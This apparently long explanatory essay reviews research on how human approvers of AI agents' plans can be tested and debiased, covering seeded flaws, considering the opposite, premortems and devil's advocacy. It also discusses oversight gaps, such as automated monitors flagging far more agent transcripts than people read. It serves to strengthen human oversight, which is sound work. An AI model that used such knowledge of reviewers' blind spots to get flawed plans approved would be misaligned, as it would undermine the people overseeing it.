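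With hit rates this close to 100%, d′ depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates, so the false-alarm rates are the firmer evidence. The effect varied greatly between models. False alarms rose from 58% to 96% in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% in two Claude models. Part of the problem was how the researchers presented the reviews. Adding the restaurant's name to each one cut false alarms with the longest trace by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three most affected models, but more detailed traces still increased false alarms.

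Chen and colleagues tested models rather than people, and the models always had the decisive evidence in front of them, which people approving plans often lack. Their result still suggests that counting refusals can mislead when material has been added to a proposal. The people in the approval-screen study began with a c of 0.75, so becoming readier to refuse brought them closer to neutral. Chen's models already refused too readily, so the same shift only produced more mistakes. A statement of objections might likewise make approvers refuse more plans without making them better at choosing which to refuse.

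### Problems with seeding

A seeded flaw is useful only if it resembles the flaws that agents produce. Reviewers will look better than they are if the flaws are obvious, and worse if nobody could reasonably catch them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* explains that making good errors often required deleting a key clause from a paper, so that a careful reader would notice something missing. The same method suits plans, since the problem with the storage plan is a fact it omits. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers and other specialists to help write their cases, and compared the errors with those ChatGPT made when it graded the same exercises.

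Another safeguard is to have people judge the planted flaws before using them. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers see two designs for a machine-learning experiment, the published one and one with a planted flaw. They choose the design they think is sounder, then learn what the flaw was and rate whether it is fair and consequential. A flaw that fails this check should not count against a reviewer who misses it.

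Editing a plan can also leave signs of tampering, such as an awkward sentence, that reviewers learn to recognise. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests of AI models by keeping the action the same and changing the situation. For example, a humidifier is a sensible choice in a very dry room but a bad one in a dangerously wet room. A tester could likewise leave the storage plan's text unchanged and pair it with a contract that either allows or forbids storage abroad.

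Even realistic seeded flaws may be easier to catch than an agent's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes checking this directly by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own flaws by their miss rate on flaws from another source. If an approver misses 40% of the agent's own flaws and 20% of seeded ones, the ratio is 2, and the miss rate on the seeded test is only half the rate on the agent's own flaws. Calculating the ratio requires finding the agent's real flaws by other means, which takes a lot of work.

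Reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, or care less because nothing real is at stake. Either could have happened among Anthropic's testers. An employer can reduce the problem by hiding seeded plans among real ones and telling staff only that this sometimes happens. Ghanem recommends keeping the set of test cases secret and changing it regularly. The software must also stop a seeded plan from running if someone approves it. Anthropic did this by changing only the text that testers saw.

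A tester needs roughly 100 flawed plans to estimate a hit rate to within about ten percentage points. If one real plan in 200 is flawed, an approver who reviews ten a day would take about eight years to see that many. Adding flawed plans on purpose shortens the wait, but it also makes flaws more common than in ordinary work. Half of the requests in the approval-screen study were unsafe, and the study lists as a limitation that professionals who rarely meet a violation may behave differently.

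The learned carelessness that Sterz and colleagues discuss is one reason to expect approvers to refuse less often over time. Another is that most refusals are unnecessary when flaws are rare. If one plan in 100 were flawed, and an approver performed as well as people did with the consequence display, only about one refusal in 20 would stop a flawed plan. Someone who keeps finding that their refusals were unnecessary will probably refuse less often.

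For this reason, regular seeding may help keep reviewers attentive as well as measure them. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists regular "anomaly injections" as an aid to vigilance and recommends recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. However, the better seeding works as training, the less its results apply to reviewers who do not receive it.

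The remaining obstacle is cost, which matters most when a law requires oversight to be effective. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. For many of these systems, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 14 doesn't set a required hit rate or false-alarm rate for overseers.

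*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that staff have had training and that a stop button exists. This is cheap but does not show that anyone would press the button. In an empirical test, overseers work for a set period while testers record whether they detect bad output and override it correctly. Such a test requires people who know how to run it, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and a company may have to repeat it whenever the system or the staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an empirical test where the checklist leaves compliance unclear.

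Regulators have so far treated seeded tests as optional. The EDPS describes its checklist as a tool for self-assessment, not formal compliance. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option to consider. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for mandatory testing of human oversight in each high-risk use.

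A test of the human reviewers alone can also miss most of the risk. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them. Even a reviewer who catches every flaw in those 50 cannot catch any in the rest. Pistillo and colleagues propose a minimum transparency standard under which companies would report how much review and decision-making they have handed over to AI agents. A seeded test could contribute to such reports if the tester planted flaws before the automated monitors ran, then counted how many got past both the monitors and the people.

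## Considering the opposite

Experiments since the 1970s suggest that an approver who misses seeded flaws will gain little from resolving to be more careful, and more from considering the opposite, which is a more specific request. With the storage plan, the approver might ask what would make the new provider a bad choice, or whether they would trust the agent's cost comparison if it had favoured staying with the old provider.

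Considering the opposite is easy to confuse with other advice. Telling people to be fair gives them a goal but nothing in particular to think about. Asking them to list pros and cons invites the reasons they already have as much as new ones. Considering an alternative means imagining another option or outcome, not necessarily the opposite one. For example, an approver could compare two new providers at length without asking whether moving the records is a mistake.

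### Why telling people to be fair does less

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) traced several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They credit Francis Bacon with noticing this failure first. They ran two experiments, each on a different bias. One concerned new evidence on social issues, which people tend to judge by whether it supports their side. The other concerned how people test their impressions of someone's personality. For example, a person who thinks a new acquaintance is outgoing might ask only about parties.

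The researchers prompted participants to consider the opposite, either with explicit instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They compared this with an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

Participants in experiments sometimes guess what the researcher wants and do it. Lord and colleagues point out that the fairness instruction was the more "demand-laden", meaning it put more pressure on participants to appear unbiased. If participants had only been trying to please the researchers, the fairness instruction should have worked at least as well as considering the opposite. The result makes more sense if people already think they are being fair. They can then agree to be fair and carry on as before, whereas being asked to consider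 the opposite gives them something new to do.

Research on hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable all along, also supports considering the opposite. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes research in which urging people to work harder, or warning them about the bias, did not reduce it. Having them write briefly how they would have explained an outcome that did not happen reduced it greatly.

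Stronger motivation may still help. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, cite an experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which participants who expected to be compared with a panel of experts and to have to justify their judgments to others showed no bias in weighing the evidence. Training can help too. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that training games improved people's decisions in a later business case, apparently because players looked less for evidence that confirmed their first idea. But those games provide practice and personal feedback, far more than a question on an approval screen does.

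### Writing a reason against one's own answer

Koriat and colleagues studied overconfidence. In earlier research, when people said they were 90% sure of an answer, they were right only about 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and stated how likely they were to be right. They answered ten questions without listing reasons. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option and rated how strong each reason was. Their confidence matched their accuracy much better when they had listed reasons. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated at least 90% likely to be right.

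This thorough list of pros and cons worked, and the second experiment tested which part of it mattered. Another 200 volunteers answered 30 ordinary questions, then 30 more for which they chose an answer and wrote reasons before stating their confidence. One group wrote the best reason supporting their answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Only the group that wrote only a reason against their answer clearly improved. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of it. The slight improvement from writing one of each could have been chance.

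The volunteers who wrote both supporting and contrary reasons often gave a contrary reason that only qualified the supporting one. Koriat and colleagues then had 44 more people write a reason for each option before choosing, and this did not help either. A short list of pros and cons can therefore look balanced even though its author has not searched separately for objections.

Practice is unlikely to explain the gain, even though the ordinary questions always came first, because the people who wrote supporting reasons had just as much practice and did not improve. Many people also found the task hard. Of the 66 asked for a reason against their answer, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in its favour. The researchers excluded these 11 from the main analysis, but the result held when they were included.

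The technique raised the share of correct answers only slightly. In the first experiment, people who wrote down a strong objection to their chosen answer were about as confident as those who wrote a weak one or none. Confidence had a correlation of −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against the chosen answer, but 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for objections lowers confidence in general, while people still rely on the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of.

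An approver who became less confident in general would refuse more plans without getting better at telling which ones are flawed. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein raise a similar doubt in *Categorical Confidence* about the few remedies for overconfidence that had worked. These seemed "directive", meaning they may have hinted to people how to change their estimates without giving them a better sense of what they knew.

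### The value of an old car

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just considered. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) notes that earlier researchers had failed to reduce anchoring by offering a prize for accuracy or warning people which way the number would pull them. Mussweiler and his colleagues tested considering the opposite on 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience.

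An experimenter arrived at each workplace with a ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked what it was worth, saying that he wanted to know whether a dent was worth repairing. He mentioned his own estimate, which was either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks. With half of the experts, he added that a friend thought this figure was too low or too high, and asked what argued against it. The experts then gave their own valuations, which averaged as follows:

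| Owner's estimate | No reasons requested | Reasons against the estimate requested |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 marks | 3,130 marks |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 marks | 2,783 marks |

The owner's estimate made a difference of 1,043 marks when he did not ask for reasons and 347 marks when he did. The size of this reduction is uncertain because each group had only 15 experts, but the owner's guess affected even experienced people who had the car in front of them.

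The valuations became less dependent on the owner's number, but they did not all become more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Experts who heard the higher estimate and gave no reasons valued the car within that range on average. Those who gave reasons against the estimate valued it below the range.

The friend's remark is another complication because it indicated whether the estimate was supposedly too high or too low. Some experts may have adjusted their valuations because of the remark rather than any reasons they thought of. Mussweiler and colleagues were more concerned about politeness, since a mechanic may not want to tell a customer that his car is worth much less than he thinks. They point out that the request for reasons also raised valuations after the low estimate, when politeness would not have stopped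 the experts from naming a higher figure.

In their second experiment, they asked 31 students to estimate the chances of two political events, one of them Chancellor Kohl's re-election. Each student first compared the chance of one event with 20% and the chance of the other with 80%, believing that these numbers were random. Some then listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it would not, and the rest listed none. Listing reasons moved estimates by about half a standard deviation in the direction the reasons supported. But the gap between the estimates that followed 80% and those that followed 20% did not change reliably.

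The reasons seem to have shifted judgments away from the anchor without removing the anchor's own effect. Such a shift helps when a judgment is biased, but it can make a sound judgment worse. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge this risk when people correct for an influence that isn't there. An approver who routinely looks for reasons to refuse may likewise reject good plans they would otherwise have accepted. The experiment had only about ten students in each group, so it is weak evidence about how reasons and anchors combine.

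### What the prompt changes

Mussweiler and colleagues explain anchoring by selective retrieval, or "selective accessibility". Someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks tests the idea that it costs 40,000 and recalls facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes. Those facts are still the easiest to remember when they make their own estimate. Asking them for reasons against the figure brings other facts to mind, such as the price of a small hatchback. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* supports the first part of this account by citing an experiment in which people recognised words associated with luxury cars faster after comparing the average price with a high figure.

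Koriat and colleagues offer a similar account of overconfidence. People search their memory until they settle on an answer, then review the evidence to decide how sure they are, and they may favour supporting evidence at either stage. An approver who reads the storage plan to see whether it would work will probably think about the saving and the quiet weekend. If they ask why it might be wrong, they may remember that some customers have rules about where their data can go, but only if they already knew about those rules.

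Hirt and Markman found evidence that retrieval is not the whole explanation. Their experiments relied on the fact that explaining why something might happen makes it seem more likely. In the first, 307 students read about two firefighters and estimated the correlation between a taste for risk and success in the job. The estimates averaged 0.65 among students who had explained why a taste for risk would help, and −0.17 among those who had explained why it would hurt. Other students explained two different relationships in turn, and their estimates averaged between 0.26 and 0.33, close to the 0.32 from students who had explained nothing. Explaining why there would be no relationship countered the effect as well as explaining the opposite relationship did.

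In the second experiment, 548 students read about an upcoming match between two fictional school football teams. Some of them explained both a narrow win and a convincing win by the same team. The facts they later recalled still favoured that team, but their predictions did not. This suggests that a second explanation does not work only by balancing what people remember. Hirt and Markman propose that it makes people realise the outcome is less predictable than they thought, which leads them to imagine further possibilities.

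The third experiment shows that the alternative has to be believable. During the 1993 baseball season, 115 fans estimated the Montreal Expos' chance of winning their division. The average estimate was 46% among fans who had explained nothing and 69% among those who had explained an Expos win. Among fans who then also explained a win by the St. Louis Cardinals, the Chicago Cubs or another team they chose themselves, the average was between 45% and 51%. It was 64% among those who then explained a win by the Florida Marlins, a new team that almost nobody expected to do well.

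Fans who had explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs gave a better ranking to the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading the division at the time, but not to the team whose win they had explained. Thinking seriously about one rival had apparently reminded them of a stronger one. An approver might benefit in the same way from comparing the storage plan with a realistic alternative, but would probably learn little from comparing it with one that nobody would choose.

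The researchers had created the biases in these experiments a few minutes earlier, and the second explanation only returned people to the views they would otherwise have held. Those views were not always right. Students who had explained nothing still estimated a positive link between risk and success, though the firefighters' profiles contained none. An approver's trust in an agent may have built up over months and could be harder to shift.

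### When looking for more reasons backfires

Asking people for many reasons against a judgment can be worse than asking for a few, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found in *When Debiasing Backfires*, which reports two experiments on hindsight bias. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The researchers told most of them that one side had won, the British for some students and the Gurkhas for others, and then asked for either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won.

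In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who had to list ten thoughts gave the other side a 24% chance on average, compared with 45% among those who listed two. Students who did not know the outcome put the chance at 55%. In the second, 79 students estimated how likely the reported result had been:

| What students knew and did | Estimated chance of the reported result |
|---|---|
| Did not know the result | 48% |
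| Knew the result, listed no thoughts | 58% |
| Knew the result, listed two thoughts | 54% |
| Knew the result, tried to list ten thoughts | 68% |

Students who tried to think of ten ways the war could have gone differently ended up more convinced that its outcome was inevitable. Sanna and colleagues argue that people draw conclusions from how hard the search is as well as from what they find, so when reasons are hard to find, they infer that there are few. Students did find it harder to produce ten thoughts than two, and the harder they found the task, the more likely they thought the reported result had been.

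The difficulty has this effect only if people take it as evidence about the event. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports experiments in which people listed four or twelve ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing twelve increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports that contracting the brow muscles while thinking about other outcomes also made the known outcome seem more likely, perhaps because frowning feels like effort.

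The evidence that a long list does harm is stronger than the evidence that a short one helps. In the second war experiment, students who listed two thoughts did not differ reliably from those who listed none, and each group had only about 20 students. The harm from long lists need not conflict with the results for the car experts. Among those who heard the high estimate, experts who gave more reasons against it tended to give lower valuations. But the experts seldom gave more than a few reasons, which probably came easily because they knew a great deal about cars.

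Approvers often know little about the plan they are reviewing. Someone who has never seen the firm's contracts may struggle to think of a fourth objection to the storage plan and conclude that it must be sound. But they would struggle just as much if the plan were about to breach a contract, because they don't know what the contracts say. Asking for one or two serious objections is safer than requiring ten. It may also help to ask approvers what they would need to know to find more.

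### Reasons people find and reasons they are given

Participants in these experiments mostly had to think of the contrary reasons themselves. The car experts heard that a friend disagreed with the price, but they had to work out why. Lord and colleagues came closest to an exception with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, but pointing out a possibility is different from supplying a finished argument for it. A statement of objections supplies the arguments, so these results are not evidence that reading one would help.

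Reading could work better in one respect, because an agent can report facts that the approver has never known, such as a contract clause that considering the opposite would not reveal. Reading may also spare the approver the long search that backfired on Sanna's students.

But that search may be part of why the technique works. The baseball fans Hirt and Markman studied went on to consider a team they had not been asked about. An approver given a finished list of objections could easily stop at the end of it, especially if the agent has answered each one. The agent would then have decided which doubts the approver considers. A direct test would ask one group of approvers to write objections to a set of plans, give the same objections to a second group to read, and compare how well each group told the flawed plans from the sound ones.

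## Premortems, or imagining that the plan has already failed

Participants in a premortem suppose that the plan has already failed, so they only have to explain why. They cannot answer that they see nothing wrong with the plan, as an approver who considers the opposite still can. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experienced people make decisions at work, devised the method for teams that have a plan but have not yet carried it out.

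### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts the exercise with a medical postmortem, which benefits everyone except the patient. He had set out a fuller version in a 2003 book, which the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem* summarises. Combined, the two versions run as follows:

1. The team studies the plan until everyone knows it.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed completely. In the 2003 version, the leader pretends to see this in a crystal ball that is too cheap to show the cause.
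3. Working alone for about three minutes, each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep to themselves to avoid giving offence.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one new reason, and they keep going round the room until the shared list is complete.
5. The team addresses the two or three most serious problems and arranges another meeting about the rest.
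6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list to check whether any of the problems are starting to appear.

In a premortem, people imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why, rather than discussing what might go wrong. Klein argues that people who look for possible problems still assume the plan will work, and that this assumption limits what they think of. A premortem also makes it easier to criticize the plan. Someone who raises a problem in a planning meeting may look disloyal, but in a premortem the leader has asked everyone for problems, and people look clever for finding good ones.

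McDermott (2023), of the American research organisation MITRE, describes how Klein demonstrated the need for this at a class in 2022. Klein gave the participants time to read the agenda and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned it, hands shot up. McDermott had noticed that the order of events was odd but assumed that Klein had his reasons. An approver who notices something odd in an agent's plan could easily make the same assumption.

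Klein gives two cases in which a premortem changed a project. In the first, which concerned software for military air-campaign planners, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it, and the team adopted it. In the second, an executive explained that a research project had "failed" because the team had no time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned a time limit in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

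In both cases someone in the room already knew the decisive fact, and the exercise got them to say it. Klein chose these cases to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often a premortem finds anything useful.

### The 30% claim

In his article, Klein cites a single experimental study, which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. He reports that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

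The word "correctly" is a mistake because, as the economist Jason Collins points out in *The premortem*, the 30% refers to the number of reasons. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. At that rate, someone who would have listed ten reasons would list thirteen. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not assess how good the reasons were.

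The researchers wrote cautiously that looking back on a future event "might improve decision-making", in a sentence that the Journal of Accountancy quotes. Later writers have made stronger claims. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a report by a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, turned the figure into an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. A health paper, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, describes it as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes.

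A premortem also makes two changes that are easy to confuse. It treats the failure as certain, and it has people look back on that failure from a later date. A leader could do one without the other. Asking "Why will this plan fail?" treats failure as certain but still looks forward, while asking "Imagine it is next March. How might the plan have turned out?" moves people in time but leaves the result open. Collins's account emphasizes certainty, since it contrasts an event that has definitely happened with one that may happen. If certainty produces the extra reasons, a leader could leave out the imagined later date and simply insist that the plan will fail.

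### Confidence after a premortem

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010, in an experiment that Collins summarises. They asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic, each using one of five procedures. Some students did a premortem, and others listed pros and cons or only cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list.

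The comparison with the cons-only list is the most informative, because those students were also looking for faults. It suggests that imagining the plan has failed lowers confidence more than just thinking about its weaknesses does. Veinott and her colleagues attribute this both to treating the failure as certain and to focusing on the reasons for it.

The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most among those who had done the premortem. People may therefore feel more confident in a plan at the end of a full session than they did midway through. One investor who uses premortems told the Journal of Accountancy that they had added "an extra level of certainty" to his team's decisions, even though the technique is meant to reduce overconfidence.

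Lowering confidence helps only if it was too high. Suppose an approver gives a plan a 90% chance of success and a premortem brings this down to 70%. The new estimate is better if 70% of similar plans succeed, but worse if 95% do. Koriat and colleagues could check their volunteers' confidence against the right answers to general-knowledge questions, but an imaginary lockdown has no actual outcome to compare with.

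A smaller 2020 study, *Premortem* by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, has the same limitation. The researchers gave 53 students an email from their university's IT department that told them to change their passwords within five days of a possible security breach. One group imagined that the plan had failed, another imagined that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two, and only the premortem group differed from the controls. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the procedure led to "better idea generation", but they report only ratings of confidence and of how well students understood the plan.

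Their second experiment is relevant to approvers, who often work alone. It found no reliable difference in confidence between students who did a premortem in a group and those who did it individually. But with only 43 students, it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it does not show that individuals find as many problems as groups do.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the largest tests, three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants in all. People predicted the NBA basketball playoffs (937 participants) or fantasy football results (708), set a health goal (615), or estimated how many anagrams they would solve (85). Some then imagined a bad outcome and explained it. Depending on the study, others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine an outcome.

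The premortem lowered people's expectations, especially compared with imagining success, but it didn't affect whether they tried to improve their results, such as by doing research or updating a prediction. Likewise, a premortem would do little for an approver who became less confident in a plan but approved it anyway.

Gandhi and colleagues also found that a premortem made people more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. Most participants were explaining their own imagined failures, so they had a motive to protect themselves. Someone reviewing an agent's plan has less reason to do so. Still, the approver of the storage plan might blame an unforeseeable power cut at the new provider. That could happen at almost any provider, so it gives them little help in telling a flawed plan from a sound one.

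*Backward planning* studied a related technique and did check predictions against what happened. In all four experiments, participants who planned a task backwards from the goal predicted later finishing times than those who planned forwards or received no instruction about direction. In the fourth, their predictions were also less biased. Because they were imagining success, these results support reversing the order of planning but do not show that imagining failure makes predictions more accurate.

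A premortem pushes judgment in only one direction, against the plan. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) uses a prompt that works in both directions, in which a language model has to explain why a forecast turned out to be too high and then why it was too low. An approver could do something similar by also imagining that they refused the plan and regretted it.

### Reasons, plans and results

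Experiments at Michigan Technological University came closer to measuring whether premortems help people carry out plans. In the first, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises with little time to plan. They used a premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the rest. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls, were less likely to become fixated, and took no longer to plan and carry out the exercises.

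This is better evidence than a change in confidence, because it is about what the teams did. But the cadets were planning short tasks that they carried out themselves, so they could act on a concern as soon as it arose. An approver hands the plan back to an agent and may not see how the agent handles each step.

The other two experiments compared the premortem with asking people to imagine the worst case, a demanding comparison because both methods direct attention to bad outcomes. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the number of reasons and solutions did not differ reliably between the methods. When 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, those who used the premortem produced more reasons than those who imagined the worst case. Groups also produced more solutions than individuals.

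The premortem may have done better the second time because the plan was unfamiliar, but the experiments differed in other ways too. In both experiments, people came up with different kinds of reasons depending on the method, and the 72 people who evaluated their own group's plan also came up with different kinds of solutions. This suggests a premortem changes what people look for, though the reasons they find aren't necessarily better.

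Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared the premortem with brainstorming. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The researchers trained each team in one of the two techniques, then gave it 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique a team had used.

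The premortem teams identified more "quality" risks and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the "black swans", severe problems that the leaders of the real project behind the scenario had missed. Those problems resemble seeded flaws, with the advantage that they really occurred. This result is the best evidence that a premortem can uncover important defects.

The experiment still has weaknesses as a guide to approvals. A risk counted as "quality" only if the experts rated it highly for both plausibility and creativity, and many serious defects, such as the storage plan's breach of contract, are too mundane to score well on creativity. The teams also reviewed a single plan that needed changes, so the experiment could not show whether a premortem would have made them object just as strongly to a sound plan. And 101 people in teams of that size make only about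 17 to 25 teams, a small sample for comparing two techniques.

The EFCOG report provides a much larger record from practice, covering 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. Participants identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session, and the average session took about three hours. Of 425 risks that project teams later entered in their official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems.

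EFCOG concludes that premortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques, but it had no comparison group. The premortem came first, so the later reviews could add only what it had missed. Any method that went first would have had the same advantage. The later reviews still added 112 risks, with a similar mix of severity. About a fifth of the premortem risks fell into the two most serious categories, so if the same was true of the later ones, the premortems missed around 20 serious risks. EFCOG suggests that the later reviews may have found additional risks because teams knew more about their projects by then, or because the reviews' checklists helped.

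### How premortems become empty

By 2019 Klein was worried enough about the misuse of premortems on Wall Street to write a paper about it, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, two former investors who had taught finance. Capital Allocators (2019), an investment podcast that interviewed all three, describes the paper as a detailed look at how to conduct a premortem properly.

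Asking what might go wrong, instead of why the plan failed, can easily spoil a premortem because participants can answer that nothing much will. According to the National Weather Service, Klein complains that ordinary "problem analysis" often comes with a subtle message that nobody should find a showstopper. Leaders don't want one, and neither do the people who wrote the plan. A premortem can carry the same message if they run it.

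Koller and Lovallo advise that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session. Klein's procedure offers less protection. The project manager reads out the first reason for the imagined failure, which may encourage others to be frank, but in Klein's 2007 version the manager also reviews the list afterwards and decides how to strengthen the plan. This lets the person with the most invested in the project decide which objections count. An agent that ran a premortem on its own plan would be in a similar position.

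Answers can also be too vague to help. McDermott tells participants to go beyond "budget, time, or management", because these reasons fit any project and suggest no remedy. EFCOG forbids talking while people write, so that the loudest members do not steer everyone else. It also recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the team who is more likely to question what insiders take for granted.

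Government offices have further reasons to hesitate over premortems. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about national security strategy, warn that news of a premortem may leak and undermine support for a policy. Participants can also use the exercise to weaken a plan or delay it in a futile effort to remove all risk. Miller and Rosenblum suggest holding premortems quietly, in a trusted group, without a written record. That may make people more candid, but the team then has no list of possible failures to reread, and outsiders have no record to compare with what later went wrong.

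A premortem usually assumes that the project will go ahead, which is the most serious difficulty with using one in an approval step. Koller and Lovallo say that it takes place after the decision to proceed and is meant to reduce the risks, not to change the decision. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) allows for abandoning a project, but only if the problems leave no other rational choice. In both of Klein's cases, the team fixed the plan and carried on.

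Koller and Lovallo think people speak freely partly because of this arrangement, since nobody who names a risk is trying to stop the project. An approver, however, must be willing to stop it. If an organisation lets the premortem decide whether a plan goes ahead, people who want the plan have a reason to keep quiet about its worst flaw. Sending the plan back for changes partly solves this, because participants can then raise a serious flaw without ending the project. It works only if the approver is prepared to refuse the revised plan too.

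### A premortem on the storage plan

For the storage plan, the leader might announce that the firm moved its customer records six months ago and that the move was a disaster. An approver working alone would probably write about failures of the storage system itself, such as some copies being corrupt, staff being unable to open the records on Monday, or a lost file taking three days to restore.

The breach of contract is harder to imagine because the proposal works as intended, with perfect copies and a bill that falls by 30%, yet the firm is still in trouble. The leader therefore has to describe a failure broader than missing the plan's own goal. The National Weather Service's version does this by adding that people outside the organisation are no longer speaking to the team.

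If the approver imagines that the firm's largest customer has stopped speaking to it, they have to ask why changing storage providers would make a customer so angry. A colleague from the legal department might know at once. An approver who has never read the contracts wouldn't, but they might ask what the firm has promised its customers about their records, and they could look that up before the agent starts copying on Friday.

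## Devil's advocates and genuine dissenters

In a premortem, everyone on the team criticises the plan. Devil's advocacy gives that job to one person, who has to argue against the plan even if they like it. The others know the critic is playing a role, and much of the research is about how much that knowledge weakens the technique.

### From canonisation to management

The Catholic Church established the role of devil's advocate in 1587, under Pope Sixtus V. When it considered declaring someone a saint, a canon lawyer with the title Promoter of the Faith looked for flaws in the candidate's character and holes in the evidence, and might argue that the reported miracles were fraudulent. A "God's advocate" argued in favour. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth notes that most of the people deciding, including the pope, tended to favour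 the candidate. The devil's advocate was also only one part of a process that could take decades or centuries.

Pope John Paul II cut back the role in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it asked Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he still led the Church to examine the evidence more carefully, but she has nothing to show that he did. Unlike the Promoter of the Faith, Hitchens was a genuine dissenter, someone who holds the opposing view.

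Management researchers became interested in organised opposition after Mason's 1969 study of dialectical inquiry, a related technique. A devil's advocate only has to attack the plan, whereas dialectical inquiry also requires someone to propose a different course of action. The management researcher Cosier considers this the fundamental difference between the two.

A devil's advocate reviewing the storage plan might argue that the agent has underestimated how often the firm needs old records quickly. Someone conducting a dialectical inquiry would draw up a rival plan, perhaps to compress the records and delete old logs, and argue for it. A genuine dissenter might be the head of IT, who thinks the firm should stay with its current provider and would say so without being asked.

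A statement of objections has elements of both techniques, since it contains criticisms of the plan and alternatives to it. But the alternatives appear only as options the agent has already rejected, whereas in a dialectical inquiry someone argues for the rival plan.

### Assigned critics compared with none

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for a group to choose a business strategy. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than groups that sought consensus. Dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy did. Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decisions.

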